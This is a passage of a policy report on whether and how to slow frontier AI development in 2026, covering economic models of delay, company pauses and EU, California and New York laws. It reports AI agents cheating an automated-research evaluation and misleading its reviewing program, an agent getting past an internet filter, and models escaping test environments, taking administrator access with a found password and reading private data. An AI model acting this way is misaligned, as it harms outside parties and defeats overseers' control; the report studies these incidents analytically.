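The United States may also be able to slow down somewhat without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. It expects limits on American computing power or automated research to use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it. If companies instead waited longer to release finished models to the public, Chinese developers would also have to wait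 for new models to copy, so the gap might hardly change. On these estimates, verifying China's conduct matters much less for a delay of a few months than for the slowdown of several years recommended in Gan's model.

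## What extra time would buy and what it would cost

Opponents of special controls want no compulsory delay, Amodei wants an extra year or two, and advocates of a halt want as long as it takes. Which of them is right depends on how quickly waiting reduces the danger and how much people lose with each year of waiting. Nobody has measured how quickly the danger would fall, and people disagree about whose losses to count.

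They also disagree about what they would be slowing down. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed the July letter on pacing, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than that of summer 2026. In the same collection of comments, Samuel Hammond predicts that once AI does all AI research, models could improve every 24 hours by as much as OpenAI's did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6. He argues that slow human work used to leave gaps between models, which gave researchers time to test each one and everyone else time to adapt. He wants companies to create such gaps deliberately. If he is right, even a long delay would only return progress to a familiar speed.

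### Whether present models are worth studying

Amodei compares trying to align the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models act as agents and sometimes deceive or cheat, so researchers can observe these faults and test remedies. He believes one or two more years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

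Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, gives a more specific list of uses for the time: interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), stronger controls on models that might be misaligned, experienced auditors, and defences against biological attack. Auditors and biological defences would be useful even if nothing researchers learn about today's models applies to later ones. Neither required capable models, so a pause in 2023 could have achieved more than Amodei suggests if governments had used it to prepare.

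Alignment research is more sensitive to timing. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists the objection that safety work may be most productive just before developers build a dangerous system. The best plan would then be to get as close as possible to building one and stop. This supports Amodei's view that a delay is worth more now than in 2023, but it also suggests that a delay would be worth even more later. However, the plan depends on knowing how close the danger is, and MIRI's third premise is that nobody can tell.

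### AI researchers and ten alignment failures

AI models may also make each month of delay more productive by doing safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), two of whom have Anthropic affiliations, tested this in August in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), leaks of private information, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

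For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and wrote up a proposed method before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the model on three to five tests. The agents read one another's results and tried again. They never saw the test questions and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

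The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model whose score rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%, so its closed fraction is one half. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

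For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on an additional test the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and almost always appeared in simulated conversations with an automated auditor. The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours each. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because only the agents could revise their methods after each result. Their best score was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck.

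In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That early version then scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This trial is closer to what a laboratory would need because a weaker model improved a stronger one, but the two were almost equally capable.

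A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight, the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to win could manipulate the tests.

The study supports Amodei's claim that current models make safety research productive. But if agents can reduce a measurable fault within two days, such faults are a weak reason for a two-year delay. Extra time matters more for faults that nobody has a test for, and for those that appear only when an agent works for days, because each experiment then takes much longer. Chen and colleagues suggest that alignment may improve more slowly than capability in such cases. They did not check whether the improvements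 survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Errors that nobody notices

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated safety research could fail even if no AI sabotages it. Much alignment research consists of tasks with no agreed test of success, and many of them are hard for people to supervise. Humans and AI could therefore overlook the same systematic errors and produce a convincing safety case for a dangerous model.

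A developer can stop if it knows that alignment research has failed, but it will carry on if it wrongly believes the research has succeeded. Thousands of extra AI-written studies would not help if they all contained the same mistake. A delay would be more useful if people spent much of it checking the research, for instance by planting known errors in studies and seeing whether reviewers found them. If no such check worked, developers would be unsure whether to end a pause even after a long time.

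### Carlsmith's case for a few years

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, examined when the benefits of restraint outweigh its downsides. He starts from the premise that safety work takes time, even if AI does most of it. Anyone who accepts that humanity might need more time to survive, but rules out slowing down, has no plan if that time turns out to be needed.

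Carlsmith first imagines ideal conditions, in which everyone complies and governments start and end the delay sensibly. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, waiting is worthwhile if each year of delay reduces the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, if the goal is to protect humanity's future, or about 1 percentage point, if the goal is to protect people alive now. He thinks safety research could easily achieve such reductions for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

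For the same reason, he criticises some advocates of a halt. If restraint continued until someone could prove that AI was safe, the other dangers might eventually outweigh the remaining risk from AI.

How long a pause must last also depends on its purpose. Carlsmith would use it mainly to have AI do alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would use it to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that even today's geniuses can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop it and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. Emulating human brains on computers might be faster with AI's help, but by one estimate fewer than 500 people work directly on it. A two-year delay would therefore be of little use to someone who doesn't expect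 either AI or unenhanced humans to solve alignment.

One practical objection Carlsmith takes seriously is that better algorithms would undermine limits on computing power, as they would MIRI's caps. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, as one estimate he cites suggests, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in just over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers could run fewer experiments, or speed up because AI did more of the work. He concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back dangerous systems for a few years, but has serious doubts that it could do so for decades.

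The risk that inspections expose secrets would also make it hard to end restraint safely. A national regulator can keep a company's methods from its competitors, but governments would not trust inspectors from rival countries to protect their secrets each time a new step needed approval. A ban with no route to approval avoids this problem, but it also prevents researchers from using what they learn to resume development.

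He worries most about power. Finding every secret project might require frightening surveillance, and a single international laboratory could itself become dangerous. Democracies might also lose their lead by holding back. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly argues that if advanced AI arrives later, society has more time to prepare but authoritarian countries are likely to control more of the future.

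Carlsmith still favours building the means to slow down while continuing technical research. He accepts that restraint might one day do more harm than good even if a significant risk of misalignment remained. His position is closest to Amodei's, but his favourable numbers are for a delay that works everywhere. If rivals continue in secret, the delay reduces the risk from AI by less, while the same number of people die of other causes each year.

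### How progress can build up during a pause

The sudden rush that critics fear at the end of a long pause would come from an overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas. It could develop as follows:

1. Governments forbid large training runs.
2. Factories continue to make chips, which companies use to serve customers.
3. Researchers continue to find more efficient training methods.
4. Governments lift the limit, and developers use all the chips and methods at once.

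Suppose the supply of chips doubles every year and the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months. After a two-year pause, developers would have four times as many chips, and each chip could do the work of eight at the start, so they could train a model with 32 times the original effective computing power. Without the pause, they would reach that level on the same day, but would have built several intermediate models first. The pause would delay an intermediate model that needed eight times the original power by about ten months.

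In this extreme case, the pause still gives researchers two years to work on existing models. But Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that society loses the chance to adapt to weaker systems before it faces much stronger ones. He adds that if a pause lasted long enough, superintelligence might run on consumer hardware, where nobody could govern it.

An overhang requires chips and methods to keep improving at close to their normal rate. If the pause halved the growth rate of both, developers would make one year's normal progress in two years, and the model that needed 32 times the power would arrive a year late. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, though customer demand would still be strong.

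A jump in AI ability also requires governments to lift the limit suddenly. Carlsmith prefers conditions that apply at each new level of ability. If governments could enforce them, these conditions would prevent developers from using the whole stock of chips and research at once. MIRI's treaty would reduce that stock by limiting both, but it would require more surveillance.

The argument is weaker against a 60-to-90-day waiting period, which leaves little time for a stock to build up. It is stronger against the AI Futures Project's rule on dividing computing power, because companies could keep buying chips for their customers and then switch them to training as soon as the rule ended.

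### Growth and the risk of extinction

Economists have tried to calculate how much danger the benefits of AI could justify. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers a society that must decide how long to use AI to grow faster, when each year of use carries the same chance of extinction.

If AI raises consumption, c, at a rate g and carries a yearly risk δ, using it for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and leaves a survival chance of e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the value, or utility, of a year of life at that level of consumption. Society does best by stopping when

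u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility when γ is 1, and less than the previous doubling when γ is higher.

Suppose AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, and that a year of life is now worth six years of consumption.

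| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4% |

The technology is the same in every row. A society with a γ of 1 accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, while a society with a γ of 2 stops before it is twice as rich. People who agree about the facts of AI could therefore disagree about whether to use it.

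Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer, for example by curing diseases. A much higher risk is then worth taking than if AI only made people richer. The risk and the benefit are both measured in lives, so it matters much less that extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

In Jones's basic model, waiting does not make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extends that model so that a pause can improve safety. After he found and corrected an error in his code, some pause was best in certain cases. His correction is a good reason not to rely on the exact output of any of these models.

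### Learning from harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how fast society should adopt a technology when it doesn't yet know how much harm the technology will do but learns more over time. It finds that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as evidence of safety accumulates.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 30% chance of causing a visible accident each year. After three years without an accident, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%, so wider use is less risky. If an accident does happen during those years, fewer people depend on the technology than if it had been widely used from the start.

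Faster growth can also be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. If the possible damage is large and increases with the technology's productivity, a more powerful version puts more at risk before anyone knows whether it is safe. Companies tend to adopt too quickly because they do not bear all the damage.

This is a good argument for staged access, and the July break-in was the kind of accident people can learn from. But the argument holds only if society survives its early mistakes. A model that behaves well until it can take control would have the same reassuring record as a safe one.

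### Deaths during the delay

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. His paper counts only the interests of people alive now.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if everyone's yearly chance of dying fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

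(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Much of the argument therefore depends on medicine that does not exist yet.

The inequality compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

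| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its level | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| By 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| By 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress usually favours launching immediately because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress favours a short delay because the risk soon becomes small. Intermediate rates of progress tend to favour the longest delays.

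People who value distant years less than near ones have less to gain from a very long life. If they discount future years by 3% annually, and the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its level each year, their best choice is to wait 29 years. Without the discount, it would be to launch immediately. It would also be to launch immediately if they kept the discount but life after superintelligence were twice as good. The old, the ill and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable.

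Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once developers have a system that is ready to launch. In one scenario, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year and 5% after that. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending at about the point when the rate drops to 5%. He therefore often favours moving quickly until the system exists and pausing before its release. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent, though the label fits Bostrom's advice about development better than his advice about release.

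This plan depends on developers keeping a finished system under control while they study it. The July break-in happened during a test, so the study period could be the most dangerous. Amodei's plan to slow down earlier gives up some of the rapid gains but depends less on stopping at the last minute.

Bostrom's results also depend heavily on how he counts deaths. He assumes 40 years of remaining life, which corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. Carlsmith considers this rate too high. About 0.75% of people currently die each year. The next table assumes an initial AI risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, and varies only the loss from each year of waiting.

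| What matters | Yearly cost of waiting | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% die | 8 months |
| People alive now, at today's actual death rate | 0.75% die | 11 years |
| Humanity's long-term survival | 0.1% risk of another catastrophe | 29 years |

The last row follows a rule from a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises. Under this rule, someone concerned only with humanity's survival should wait until the yearly percentage gain in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly chance of another existential catastrophe. The 11-year delay is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. Both longer delays would also shrink if safety research ran out of easy discoveries. Even so, the death rate Bostrom uses accounts for much of the apparent case for haste.

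### When speed, a short delay or a long one is best

Moving at full speed makes sense if the risk from AI is a few per cent or less, or if no realistic amount of research would reduce it much. It also makes more sense if superintelligence would quickly save many lives or remove other grave dangers. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce the total danger only if the risk from AI is high relative to those other dangers. However, if the risk from AI is very high and research cannot reduce it, the best choice may be never to build superintelligence.

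A delay of one to a few years is best if the risk is substantial, current models are useful to study and early safety gains are large. It also makes sense if governments could enforce restraint for a few years but not much longer. These assumptions seem the most plausible of the three sets, though the evidence for large early gains comes mainly from faults that researchers can already measure.

A delay of decades makes sense only if research keeps reducing the risk from AI, the danger from other causes is low, and controls hold the whole time. It is also much more attractive if future generations count as much as people alive today. ControlAI's proposed 20-year delay would be reasonable on those assumptions, but the one Carlsmith doubts most is that enforcement would last.

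Governments do not have to fix the length of a delay in advance. Bostrom also models regular safety tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best policy in this model is to launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. But a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe still passes four out of five tests in the model, and testing is useful only if the people in charge will act on a failure.

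## How companies and governments have acted so far

Safety tests slow AI development only if developers are willing to stop in response to the results. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each sometimes interrupted training, held back finished models or limited their use, often for only a few weeks, while most of their other work continued. No law required them to do this, and outsiders could confirm only part of what the companies said they had stopped.

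### OpenAI's pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

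On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider pause. For two weeks it had stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Many research jobs involving Astra or hacking remained stopped too, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said teams could not proceed until they met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

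This came close to what advocates of pacing want, because a threshold chosen in advance interrupted work on a model before its release. But OpenAI had set the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it, and decided when the safeguards were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework, because its models were reaching limits it had largely drawn up in 2023.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run. According to Rodriguez, the researchers who tested the model had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe. Their doubt is not evidence that Astra was dangerous, and OpenAI limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. But the company was willing to release the model despite that doubt. If developers had been required to prove their models safe, the inconclusive test would have delayed the release.

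A second pause began later that month. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September, the company had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models and stop running them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would restart once it was confident in additional safeguards, but set no date.

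On 28 September OpenAI also halted GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised.

Even so, OpenAI kept selling and launching other models. On 22 September, two days after the agent got past the filter, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the price of their predecessors, according to World Journal's *OpenAI安全評估提前到訓練階段 AI雙雄新模型「降價」搶客*. The company probably lost research time because of the pauses and some sales because it shelved a model, but outsiders don't have the figures to calculate either loss.

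They could not confirm most of it either. Anyone can see that a promised product has not appeared, but they can't see why, and a stopped training run leaves no public trace. On the day of the September launches, OpenAI announced that outside assessors would examine models from the training stage onwards, rather than shortly before release as had been usual. If those assessors are allowed to publish what they see, they could confirm the next pause.

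### Anthropic's delay of Mythos

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. This was its earliest act of restraint and probably the one that set it back most. Amodei later claimed that the delay had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Freedom Bunker. Outsiders could see that the model was unreleased, but they could not measure the lead Anthropic gave up.

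Staged access is supposed to give defenders a head start over attackers, but poor security can eliminate that lead within hours. In April, Anthropic declared a preview version too dangerous for public release, and a group on the chat service Discord gained unauthorised access to it the same day. On 9 June, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning after accidents involving its own models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet, and four models reached other organisations' computers in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access and read a person's private data.

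### The move from November to January

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, although no accident had prompted the delay. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as WPXI reported, and he promised to extend the delay if the work was not finished by January.

Anthropic delayed pretraining but continued research on a smaller scale. It also postponed the full internal use of one advanced model to allow more testing and monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, and held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Limiting internal use probably slows development more than delaying release.

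Dozens of Anthropic engineers also moved from the teams that train and run models to work on alignment and security, and the company was transferring more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic set up isolated computer clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security faults in its own systems. Moving senior people away from building models is a real sacrifice, and its effects may last longer than a six-week delay.

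The financial cost of the delay is harder to judge. On the day of the announcement, the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes, which forced index funds to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of the delay. The jump in Anthropic's share price that day is therefore weak evidence that investors expected no cost.

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. Its effect would be small. In the earlier example of four models that each do research twice as fast as the last, a company that kept working with its older models during each wait would finish the fourth model 28 days late with a 14-day wait, compared with 128 days with a 75-day wait.

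### Whether Anthropic slowed down at all

The technology newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day rule. It has not said that anyone checks its compliance with the rule or that it will publish records of it.

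Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its share prospectus of 26 October. It said it had put off pretraining a frontier model for more than a month to protect against theft, and it listed the delay among its business risks because safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Five weeks later, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei presented the delay as an example of pacing and added alignment as a reason.

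The prospectus weakens Anthropic's claim to be making a sacrifice for pacing, but it strengthens the claim that a delay took place. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a company can be sued for false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic's reasons were probably mixed, but a six-week delay for security gives alignment researchers as much time as one for pacing.

Anthropic has answered the complaint about continuing releases more directly than the complaint about proof. Dianne Penn, who manages its research products, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". Amodei largely agrees with his critics about proof. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and used this to argue for legislation.

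Embedded evaluators could resolve much of the question before any law passes. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, because they want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic could, at fairly little risk, let evaluators publish records of when training began and which models researchers used, since these would reveal less than its training methods.

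### What competitors did meanwhile

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next model. On 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. In the same month, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

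Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had broken into another company. Chinese developers published new flagship models nearly every month of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that called most loudly for restraint, were also competing hard. On 22 September, OpenAI announced its cheaper models minutes after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, which cost customers about 40% less than the previous version.

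Nobody announced a matching delay in the weeks after Anthropic's, but these releases do not rule out that one company's restraint influences others. Google had probably trained most of its autumn models before Amodei's September essay, and any change in its plans might not show in its products until 2027.

Release dates also don't fully show how far AI development has progressed. In late November, people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic said that both companies had models far more capable than anything on sale and considered them too dangerous to release. If this is true, the companies are holding back deployment much more than development.

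### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, matched levels of dangerous ability with safeguards. The company committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that no longer contains an unconditional promise to stop.

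Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development because the danger depends on what all developers do. If only the careful companies stopped, it argued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer repeated the remark in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

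The version of July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains commitments for three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
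- **All competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every company with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

No commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Yet people who fear a race worry about this situation most, and Amodei believes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. It did delay in November without having claimed that any of the three situations applied, so it did more than it had promised in writing. The weakness of the promise matters more for the future, when stopping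 might mean losing much more than six weeks.

The term "highly capable" also leaves room for judgement. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress is twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a major cause. In the policy's example, progress that would normally multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year would multiply it by 81.

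METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, largely because of AI, which comes close to that second test. But METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and it looked only at well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns overall capability, so the estimate does not show whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Even if it had, the company would have to delay only if one of the conditions about competitors also held.

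Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up in February. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that the original promise to delay when necessary would have been strange if it had an unstated exception for when others carried on. Another pointed to early writing about such policies that discussed escape clauses. The 2024 version had such a clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had already created a serious danger without equivalent protection. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the harsher view among observers that Anthropic broke its word and that other companies' safety promises now deserve less trust too.

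In April 2025, OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez summarises this as permission to cut corners when someone else does, which is a little unfair, because OpenAI attached conditions. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

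Under the current wording, OpenAI decides whether it has met those conditions, when it has the most to gain from saying yes. The conditions would be valuable if someone else applied them.

In a trust dilemma, a promise to hold back as long as others do can start an agreement. Anthropic's second commitment is such a promise, but it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which companies do not now have. OpenAI's clause lets one careless company loosen standards elsewhere. Both policies would be more useful if an outside body checked every developer, and Anthropic calls for such a body in its policy.

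### Europe can withdraw a model from its market

The European Union has stronger formal powers over frontier models than any other Western government. Its AI Act placed duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself and require changes. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

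This gives Europe influence over release, but much less over development. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and mostly leaves out models that a company uses only internally. An American developer could train a model in the United States, keep it out of Europe and use it to build the next one. The Commission could make that choice expensive by denying the company European customers, but it could not order the training to stop.

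### The laws of California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. The law also protects whistleblowers.

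Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, but it cannot stop a training run or a release. The largest fine is tiny for Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing. Companies also have much freedom in what they write in the safety documents the law requires. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic produced one document to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

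New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The bill the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's office negotiated that prohibition out. Lawfare reports that start-ups doubt whether the revenue threshold that both states use spares them the cost of complying.

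These laws give states information about AI development but no power to slow it. They can still help a later slowdown, because officials who receive reports about internal use will know more about how fast companies are automating research, and employees can report a broken promise with some protection.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

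Amodei welcomed the accord as support for the kind of outside evaluation he wanted. It also includes companies that had shown less interest in his proposals, which Anthropic could not have achieved alone. An auditor might confirm whether a company had kept a promised pause. But signing did not commit anyone to pause, and a company that ignored its auditor would break no law. Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model seven weeks after it signed, without breaching the accord.

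### Federal bills and pre-emption

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier safety. Much of the debate there was about pre-emption, the use of a federal law to override state laws. In December 2025 Trump had tried to discourage state AI laws without new legislation, by ordering the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. Attorneys general from 22 states objected, and the effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

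That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans, disclose their risk assessments before each release, and give licensed auditors full access to their records, staff and systems every six months. Each violation could cost them $1 million per day, a much stronger penalty than California's.

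In return, states including California, New York and Illinois would lose for three years the power to legislate on how companies build AI, though they could still regulate its use. The audit rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Senate draft by the Republican Marsha Blackburn would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Its audits would check high-risk AI systems for political bias, which has little to do with the pace of AI development.

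Anthropic's position on pre-emption has been inconsistent. In its June *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong as its own proposed framework. The bill it was promoting in October would have overridden several kinds of state rule but was much weaker than that framework. In November Amodei again argued for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

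By then Trahan was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Obernolte, and might go ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the new version would override only weaker state laws, widen incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. If passed, the bill would be the first federal law aimed at the internal research that waiting periods are meant to slow, though disclosure and audits alone would not slow that research.

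### Whether any government can enforce a slower pace

The table compares these measures with the outline that Amodei published in November.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Training | Internal use | Release | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notice of large runs | Mostly exempt | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Sale in the EU |
| California SB 53 | In force | No approval needed | Risk summaries to the state | Published report | None |
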